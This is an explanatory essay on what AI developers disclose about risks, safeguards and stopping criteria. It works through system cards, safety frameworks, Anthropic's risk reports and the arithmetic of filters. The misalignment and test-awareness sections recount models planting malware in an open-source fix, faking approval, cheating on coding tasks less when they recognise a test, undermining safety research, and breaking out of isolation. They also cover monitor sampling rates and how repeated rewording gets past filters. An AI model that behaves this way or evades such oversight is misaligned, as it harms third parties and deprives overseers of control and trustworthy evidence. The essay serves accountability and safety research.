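# What AI developers should disclose about risks, safeguards, and when they would restrict or halt a system

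## What a safety disclosure is and who relies on it

A safety disclosure is a document in which a company that builds or sells an AI system explains what harm the system could do, what protects people from that harm, and when the company would restrict the system or shut it off. Readers usually want to know whether the system is safe enough to use and who would stop it if it were not.

The harms range from mundane to extreme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists false medical information and buggy code among the failures that developers already have to prevent, alongside cyberattacks and the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to catastrophic risk, meaning threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It handles other harms in its usage policy and its research.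 A parent who worries about what a chatbot tells a teenager may therefore find nothing relevant in a long and careful document, so it helps to check first which harms the company chose to cover.

### From the developer to the person affected

A model developer trains an AI model and releases it or uses it itself. A product maker builds a product or service on a model, usually one trained by another company. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a market in which a host, such as Hugging Face or Amazon Bedrock, often sits between the two. Users and third parties are at the end of the chain. Third parties are people who don't use the system but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose CV is ranked by a recruiter's software.

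Companies that build products on a model know their customers, but they know less than the developer about how the model was trained and tested, and have to take it largely on trust. The developer, in turn, cannot foresee every product. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI recommends that developers tell these companies the model's intended uses, its limitations, the steps that reduce its risks and how to build on it safely. It also recommends channels for product makers and users to report problems back.

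A product maker also needs to know which safeguards come with the model and which it must add. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, monitoring, limits on access, or training that teaches the model to refuse. The same model can come with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two forms of one model, and Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A product maker can learn little from a test result without knowing which form was tested.

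Product makers face a harder situation when they build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Partnership on AI notes that once the weights are out, the original developer effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. If such a system turns out to be dangerous, the product maker has to stop it, because perhaps nobody else will. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a template for a "safety card" to help these product makers. It has fields for the model's ancestry, each kind of safety training and whether humans or another AI supplied the feedback, and the tools the model can reach, such as web browsing or a file system.

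Users need much less information, in plainer words. They need to know what goes wrong and how often, what not to use the product for, and where to report a problem. Anthropic (2026) publishes condensed summaries of its system cards on its Transparency Hub. Third parties need a way to find out that a system affected them and an address for complaints. Companies easily forget these people because they sign no contract and buy nothing.

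Policymakers, investors and insurers also need to check safety claims, as Brundage and colleagues point out. People with no formal stake make plans based on what companies publish, too. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

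### From description to promise

Most of these documents descend from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to failures like those of commercial face recognition systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that such systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that they made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. These flaws were discovered only after the systems were in use, because the documentation, if any existed, contained very little about how well a model worked and for whom.

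The proposed remedy was a record of one to two pages under nine headings, running from model details and intended use to caveats, with test results broken down by group. One example covered a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Under "Ethical Considerations", the developer was to identify who might be harmed, the likelihood and size of the harm, and what it had done to reduce the risk. If it could not determine these, it should say that it had considered them and that the answer remained unknown.

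Such a card is already a small risk assessment, but it has two gaps. Mitchell and colleagues intended it to accompany a model after a review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks, so the card doesn't cover the decision to release the model or the reasons for it. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize the format enough to prevent misleading cards.

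In 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed "system cards" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. The cards would cover a whole product rather than only its model, showing how the components interact and what data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented them as a way to help everyday users. The term now means the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) credits OpenAI's card for GPT-4 with helping to establish this kind of document. These cards are often long, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4 has 124 pages.

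Also in 2023, companies began to publish promises about what they would do. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea of a policy in which a developer specifies what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR, a non-profit then named ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer that could not reliably block such help would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

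A standing policy of this kind is generally called a safety framework, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts a total of twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025.

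### The documents and how they fit together

| Document | When it appears | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | With a model | Intended uses, basic facts, test results, limitations | Product makers, researchers |
| System card | With a model, usually a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) | Tests, risks and safeguards for that model | Product makers, researchers, journalists, regulators |
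| Safety framework | Standing policy, revised from time to time | Which risks the company tests for, its capability thresholds, what it will do at each | Regulators, the public, the company's own staff |
| Risk report | Every few months | The company's overall judgement of the risk from all its models | The public, outside reviewers, the company's board |
| Confidential filing | At intervals, or after a serious incident (an event that causes or nearly causes grave harm and that a law or policy says the company must report) | Details too sensitive to publish | A regulator |

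The labels are only a rough guide. Google's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's "Critical Capability Levels". A separate report defines those levels and gives the grounds for the verdict, and Samadi observes that the statement has little meaning without it. Many model cards say little about risk. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90 percent, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

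The risk report is the newest of these forms. Anthropic issued the first under its current policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it had released a model. Unlike a system card, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's activities, weighs abilities and safeguards together, and assigns each risk an overall level. It also covers internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release, which outsiders may not have known about. The 186-page August 2026 edition, for example, revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

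Some information never reaches the public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish public documents such as system cards from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that only governments receive details of training and of models still in development. Governments, independent experts and other developers that share such information in return would receive test results and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that public documents rarely contain enough detail to establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

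### The chain of claims

Whatever its format, a full disclosure amounts to five claims, each resting on the ones before it.

1. This harm is possible. The company gives a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause the harm and by what steps.
2. It is this likely. The evidence may be test results, past incidents or expert judgement.
3. This safeguard reduces it by this much.
4. This much risk remains. The term for what is left once the safeguards are in place is residual risk.
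5. This finding would make us stop. A stopping criterion is a condition, stated in advance, under which the company will restrict, pause or withdraw the system.

Developers state when they would halt a system more often in the safety framework than in the system card, so a reader may need both. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it reviewed.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, using another company's model, and publishes an account of the risk. The chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, and in tests it did so in 0.4 percent of its answers to dosage questions. A filter catches 90 percent of the dangerous answers. Customers ask 50,000 dosage questions a month, so about 20 dangerous answers will reach them each month (50,000 × 0.004 × 0.1). Pharmacists check a sample of the answers customers saw, and if more than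 0.1 percent are dangerous, the chain turns off dosage answers until it finds the cause.

Twenty dangerous answers a month may well be too many, but a reader can at least argue about that number. Without the test result, the reader can't work out the total. A filter that catches 90 percent of dangerous answers could still let through 20 a month, or 200 if the model errs ten times as often, however reassuring 90 percent sounds. The stopping criterion also loses its meaning, because nobody can tell whether a rate of 0.1 percent would be alarming or normal. If the disclosure includes the test result but omits the stopping criterion, the reader knows what to expect normally but not what the chain would do if things got worse.

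If the pharmacy copied the 0.4 percent from the developer's system card, the figure comes from tests run without the pharmacy's instructions or customers. Samadi notes that OpenAI included a similar warning with its figures for the model o1, saying that the system prompt and other features of the released product could make it perform differently from the near-final version the company had tested.

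The pharmacy might add that rival chatbots make the same mistake just as often. That claim is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose. It could matter to a regulator deciding where to step in, but it doesn't make the dose any safer for the customer who takes it. Anthropic reports both the marginal risk of its models and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

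For catastrophic harms, nobody has a rate like 0.4 percent, and companies argue mostly in words. Some of these arguments are easy to follow. In Samadi's account of Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, the company puts the model's chemistry and biology abilities in a probable high-risk category before safeguards, then argues that safeguards reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. A reader can see that the conclusion depends on the safeguards and look for evidence about them.

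Other disclosures contain the relevant information but present it poorly. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 included a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, criticized Anthropic for reporting this and other setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

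A safety disclosure can also include an argument that is too weak to support its conclusion. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development as "very low". It devoted about five pages to that argument, compared with about forty-five on sabotage by AI models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic also shared unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The risk may still be very low.

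## Reporting the risk assessment

METR could dispute Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research because Anthropic had published its argument for the rating. When a company publishes only a rating, outsiders have no argument to examine. Section 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version) lists what the company's risk reports must contain. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, but the list is detailed enough to use as an example, and readers can also learn from what it omits.

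Under that section, Anthropic has to explain how it chose which risks to assess and give the threat model for each. It then reports the evidence on what its models can do and how they tend to behave, and describes its safeguards and how well they work. From this it derives the absolute risk that remains for each threat and an overall level of risk, and explains whether and why the benefits justify that risk. If a safeguard changed or lapsed in a noteworthy way since the last report, Anthropic must also disclose that and discuss how it affected the risk.

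### Choosing and describing the harms

A company can make its risk assessment look better by leaving a harm out. Anthropic's policy names four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research and development. It does not list cyberattacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, called cyberattacks the biggest driver of change in the company's report, although they have no chapter or rating of their own there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd but granted that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves.

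Readers can have that argument because Anthropic names its threats and the standard of catastrophe behind them. It disclosed less in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a response to a questionnaire for the G7 countries. When asked how it defines and classifies risks, it referred readers to its own website. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues published in April 2026. An easy remedy would be for each company to publish a page of the risks it considered and left out, with a sentence explaining each omission.

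A company needs to describe each harm it has picked precisely enough that someone else could check whether a model is close to causing it. Anthropic's account of novel weapons comes near this standard, since a biologist can dispute each part of it and design a test for it. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would have to replace a specialist the team would otherwise need to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred leading people in the field. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

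Anthropic revised this description in May 2026. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" such attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August report, Anthropic concedes that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift (extra ability) but still places them below the new threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It is hard to see how the same model could have stayed below the old threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to describe the danger better, and the new wording may well be better. But when a company moves a threshold, it should publish its verdict under both versions, because otherwise readers can't tell whether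 the model became safer or the definition became narrower.

Section 3.3 has no item for the people exposed to a harm. This hardly matters for a pandemic, which exposes everyone, but an assessment of most other harms is of little use unless it includes roughly how many people are exposed, which groups they belong to, and whether they can avoid the harm.

### The tests and how hard the testers tried

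If a model does badly on a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Efforts to bring out an ability, which researchers call elicitation, include better prompts, more attempts, software tools, extra training on the task, and removing the model's tendency to refuse. An outsider therefore needs to know which version of the model the company tested, whether the safeguards were on, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and how much the testers spent.

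Anthropic's first policy set some numbers for testing, such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general requirement that testers match the effort it expects from potential attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. It reasoned that specific methods go out of date, which is fair. However, outsiders could have checked the 1 percent figure, but they now need the company to supply new details each time to judge whether testers tried as hard as a terrorist group would.

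Readers also need something to compare a score with. One of the better examples in the August report is CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 percent could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic had removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably, so these scores understate how much of the original set the models can solve. With this information, readers can see how far the models are from a dangerous score and question whether 85 percent is the right threshold.

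Other tests depend on a few people's opinions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on exercises with human experts to reach its verdict on novel weapons, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. One person's view can change the result when the panel is that small. The expertise is scarce and the panel may have been the best available, but developers should report the panel's size alongside the verdict.

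Companies can express uncertainty by giving a range or by stating what would change their minds. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the assessment. Such a section is more useful than a general admission that the science is young, because readers can watch for those observations.

### One threat followed through the August 2026 report

An outsider can follow Anthropic's case on misalignment more closely than any other part of the August report. Anthropic calls a model's internal computation misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The threat is that a model with wide access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems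 or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen, including a model planting backdoors in code for future models to use, poisoning training data, or copying itself to outside computers.

Anthropic then divides the misalignment that could arise without anyone intending it. Some of it is known. The rest is unknown and severe, and is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in narrow circumstances. For each kind,

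risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic has no numbers for these quantities and fills them in with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, already observed | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
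| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, judged together with harm | Low, judged together with probability | Low |

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition and helpful only to someone who can measure the terms. That seems slightly harsh, because the breakdown does show which judgement matters most. Anthropic is only moderately confident that it could prevent the harm if a model were misaligned across the board without anyone knowing, so its case depends on such undetected misalignment being very unlikely.

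Anthropic considers this unlikely because it believes its models have no strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around its oversight without leaving evidence. In tests, the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic concedes that if it is wrong about these capabilities, many of its other claims also fail.

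Another step in the argument is that a misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, and Anthropic would catch at least one attempt. The strength of this claim depends on how much of the model's activity the company checks. If a monitor checks a random 25 percent of actions and recognizes every bad one it checks, it has a 94 percent chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions. If it checks 0.2 percent, the chance is 2 percent, and it would take about 350 bad actions for the chance to reach 50 percent. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's new rating all happened in traffic that one of the company's monitors samples at 0.2 percent. Anthropic runs other checks too, so its real chance of catching an attempt should be higher, but readers can't judge the claim without the sampling rate.

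One set of incidents occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In late July, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access available. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets, for a total of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor, sent an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malware hidden inside, and used a second account to make the change look approved. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

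Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz pointed out that the formula covers only accidental misalignment, and that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low". He would lean towards "medium", and he doubts that anyone has a strict definition of these words.

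The report includes a 24-minute review of the draft by an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review included a note on the model's conflict of interest and a complaint that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in greater detail with more time. A review by the model being assessed is weak evidence that the assessment is right. Publishing the complaints was still useful because it shows readers where the internal evidence looked worse than the text suggested.

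Anthropic also corrected an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that had not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered these platforms in the February report, and wrote that similar unknown problems now seemed more likely.

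As of August, Anthropic rated all four threats "low". That label covers both a danger that Anthropic thinks its arguments have nearly ruled out and novel weapons, about which it reports substantial uncertainty. Rud.is found the labels the least interesting part of the document and the incident write-ups the most useful. I agree about the labels, but I think the arguments are more useful than that ranking implies.

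### When a model recognizes a test

Much of the evidence in these reports comes from tests, and recent models often recognize when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a finding that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The share rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

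An experiment in the August report illustrates why this weakens the evidence. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, and the trained model often cheated on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. When researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and its written reasoning often mentioned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in the test. Labelling the tasks as a test made no significant difference to the model before this training. The labelled test would therefore have underestimated how often the trained model cheats.

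Developers have some ways to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes attempts to measure when the model recognises a test without saying so, and to suppress the internal activity that represents this recognition. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress that activity, its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves.

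A model can also do damage by mistaking a real setting for a simulation. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet. Researchers then edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, and the model still took offensive actions. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

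Running more tests of the same kind won't remove this problem. A company can publish how often the model recognized each test as a test and how its behaviour differed when it did, and give more weight to evidence from actual use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for moving in that direction by releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose five companies each offer a model that can guide an amateur through making a certain poison. Without AI, two amateurs a year would succeed. With the five models, 22 would, so AI accounts for 20 poisonings a year, or four per company. If one company withdrew its model, three of its four poisoners would switch to a rival and one would give up.

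That company's absolute risk is four poisonings a year, and its marginal risk is one. Each of the other four companies can truthfully report the same figures. Together the five companies cause 20 poisonings a year, but their marginal risks add up to five, so the other 15 are not included in any company's marginal figure.

The figures also depend on the baseline. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) measures how much more harm attackers did with AI than they could have done without it. Against that baseline, the five models are responsible for all 20. A company that writes "our model adds little risk" should therefore say what it is comparing the model with.

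The case for marginal reasoning is serious. In the example, withdrawing one model prevents one poisoning but deprives all of that model's honest users of its benefits. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach because of what it calls a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The case for marginal reasoning is strongest when an open-weight equivalent is already free to download, because restricting one more model does little good.

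But every company can make this argument at once. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid the risk from a rival's model, but the rival could withdraw that model tomorrow, and may be keeping it on sale because Anthropic's is. In the example, each company's decision to stay looks almost harmless, but 20 poisonings would be prevented if all five left together. The baseline also rises over time, because each new release adds to the existing risk against which the next company measures its own.

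Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the risk across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal contribution is small, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. These rules make the argument public, but the other four companies can still use it just as freely unless someone sets a limit that applies to all of them.

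### How much risk is acceptable

Even a precise estimate of absolute risk doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides during planning, before any analysis, how much risk it will accept, and later compares the results with that standard. They find open problems at every stage of this process for frontier AI, and warn that emerging safety practices often diverge from established frameworks or may undermine them.

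The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company using ISO 31000 can count both a lost market and an injured customer as risks, but only the injury counts under Guide 51. Two companies using different standards could therefore both report that they had reduced risk to an acceptable level and mean quite different things. Anthropic admits in its policy that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

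Older industries have firmer numbers for risk. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable record of failures to calculate from, so a number for catastrophic risk would be mostly guesswork. Readers would still learn from it how much risk the company is willing to accept. If "low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. The public could debate whether any product is worth that, but it can't if the company says only that the risk is "low".

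### Who bears the harm and who gains

Anthropic says it aims for its models to do more good than harm "from the perspective of the world at large". A model can meet that aim even if some people are harmed and get nothing in return. Customers get useful work out of it and shareholders get the profits, but a person whom someone defrauds with its help may never have used it. The benefits section of the August report discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company at all, so readers can't weigh them against the risk of one model or tell whether the people at risk share in them.

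Consent also matters, because third parties have not agreed to anything, unlike users, who accept terms of service even if few read them. The British safety evaluation exposed the volunteers who maintained the open-source project to an attack by an AI model, though they had not agreed to take part. An ethical account would cover what the testers owed these volunteers and whether anyone told them.

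Averages can hide unequal effects, as with the smile detector in the original model card proposal. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 2 percent of conversations overall, the rate could be 1 percent for most users and 21 percent for the one user in twenty who writes in a less common language. Who took part in the judgement also matters. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, colleagues comment on it, and the company usually asks trusted outside experts for feedback. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide. The procedure has no step for hearing from people who might be harmed.

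Two public documents start with the people an AI system affects. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. They must consider whether AI is a proportionate way to reach their goal, who will be affected, and how to involve them, before they assess the system against principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is an international guideline for assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. An organisation that follows it records the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, the interested parties, and the benefits and harms to them. The fundamental rights assessments that the EU requires from some users of high-risk systems have a similar purpose.

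Both work best when the system has a specific use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't interview everyone it might affect, and neither document is much help against an attacker trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's threat models are far stronger there. But developers know many of the common uses of their models, such as medical questions, homework and companionship. They could assess those uses in this way and publish the results next to the chapters on weapons.

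System cards already cover some of these harms, though less thoroughly. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports whether the model meets named thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and gives results from various cyberattack tests. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes tests on child safety, self-harm, political even-handedness and social stereotypes. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework concerns discrimination, dependence or children, so a bad result on one of those tests doesn't trigger any response set out in advance by the framework. The tests are also narrow, so a model that avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions might still rank job applicants unfairly.

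Emotional dependence is especially hard to test before release because it develops over weeks of conversation, but companies can measure it once a system is in use. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

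## Reporting safeguards and how well they work

A company's estimate of residual risk depends on how much harm it thinks its safeguards prevent. Anthropic's August report expressed that quantity in words such as "low" and "somewhat low". Readers can check such a judgement only if they know what each safeguard does, whom it covers and how often it fails.

### What to publish about each safeguard

A useful entry for a safeguard answers eight questions. The table shows what an imaginary chatbot company might publish about a filter that blocks requests for help making poisons.

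| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What harm does it address? | People using the chatbot to make poisons |
| Where does it act? | On each request, before the model answers |
| Which products and users does it cover? | Everyone on the website and the app, but not customers of other companies that build on the model |
| Who is exempt? | 40 toxicology laboratories, after identity checks |
| How did the company test it, and who did the testing? | Staff tried 2,000 harmful requests and 50,000 ordinary ones, and an outside firm spent 300 hours trying to get past it |
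| How often does it miss? | On 5 percent of the harmful test requests |
| How often does it block legitimate use? | On 1 percent of the ordinary test requests |
| What happens when it fails? | Staff suspend the account, repair the filter and publish an account of the failure within 30 days |

Where a safeguard acts determines who can remove it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts current practice into five kinds. Two of them, filtering the data a model learns from and later training the model to refuse, change the model itself. Monitoring and access control work only on computers the developer controls, so they no longer apply when someone downloads a model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The fifth, testing before release, helps the developer decide on release conditions and design the other safeguards, but it blocks nothing by itself.

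Companies can easily leave exemptions out of their reports, and an unreported exemption can invalidate a risk assessment, as happened when Anthropic overlooked its contractors' platforms. Other exemptions are deliberate, such as OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted security workers models with weaker safeguards because the normal ones obstruct their work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5 percent of the requests defenders typically make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. The share was 2.0 percent in the programme's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and 95.0 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the higher tier.

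In publishing these figures, OpenAI is unusually frank about how much a safeguard hinders honest users. The figures probably come from a set of especially risky requests, since OpenAI recommends the lower tier to most defenders and would be unlikely to do so if that tier refused 98 percent of their work. OpenAI also describes the conditions for access, which include identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations. But approved partners can build these models into services for their own clients, so people OpenAI has not vetted may also benefit from the exemption. To judge the exemption, readers would also need to know what share of attackers' requests each tier refuses.

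### What a 95 percent filter does in a day

Suppose the imaginary company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter, A, catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Each day it misses 5 harmful requests (100 × 0.05) and flags about 100,000 legitimate ones (9,999,900 × 0.01). Only about one flagged request in a thousand is harmful. If the company blocks every flagged request, it also blocks those 100,000 or so legitimate ones. If it has people check the flagged requests instead, at a minute each, it needs more than 200 full-time reviewers.

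The company then adds filter B, which catches 90 percent of harmful requests and also wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones. How well the filters work together depends on how the company combines them and whether they make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed per day | Legitimate requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A alone | 5 | About 100,000 |
| Block if A or B flags the request, with independent errors | 0.5 | About 199,000 |
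| Block if A or B flags the request, with errors on the same requests | 5 | About 100,000 |
| Block only if A and B both flag the request, with independent errors | 14.5 | About 1,000 |

Suppose filter A misses 5 harmful requests a day and filter B misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, B catches nine in ten of the requests that A misses, which leaves an average of one miss every two days. If both filters fail on the same requests, B catches none of those 5 and adds no protection. This could easily happen if both filters learned from the same examples, or if neither works well in Swahili. A company that tests each filter separately and multiplies the miss rates will estimate 0.5 misses a day in either case. It has to run both filters on the same set of harmful requests to find out whether they miss the same ones.

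The miss rate per request also understates what a persistent person can do, because someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past filter A, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A company that suspends accounts after three flagged requests has much better protection than one that lets people keep trying, even if their filters are identical.

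Nobody can measure a filter's miss rate by searching real traffic for 5 harmful requests among nearly 10 million harmless ones, so companies use test sets. The size of the test set limits what they can conclude. If a filter catches all 200 harmful requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The test requests may also be easier to catch than those of a skilled attacker.

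A disclosure has to give both error rates, the number and origin of the test requests, the estimated number of harmful requests, the total volume, and the result for all the filters working together. A company that considers its volume a trade secret can instead give rates per million requests. For Filter A, these would be 0.5 harmful requests missed and 10,000 legitimate requests flagged per million, which is far more useful than "95 percent effective".

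### OpenAI's safeguards, from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, outlines how the company protects against harm from its most capable models at each stage of their development. It followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The company relies on four layers: alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers intend; isolation, which restricts what the model can reach; filters that block dangerous requests and actions; and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm, or at least alert someone.

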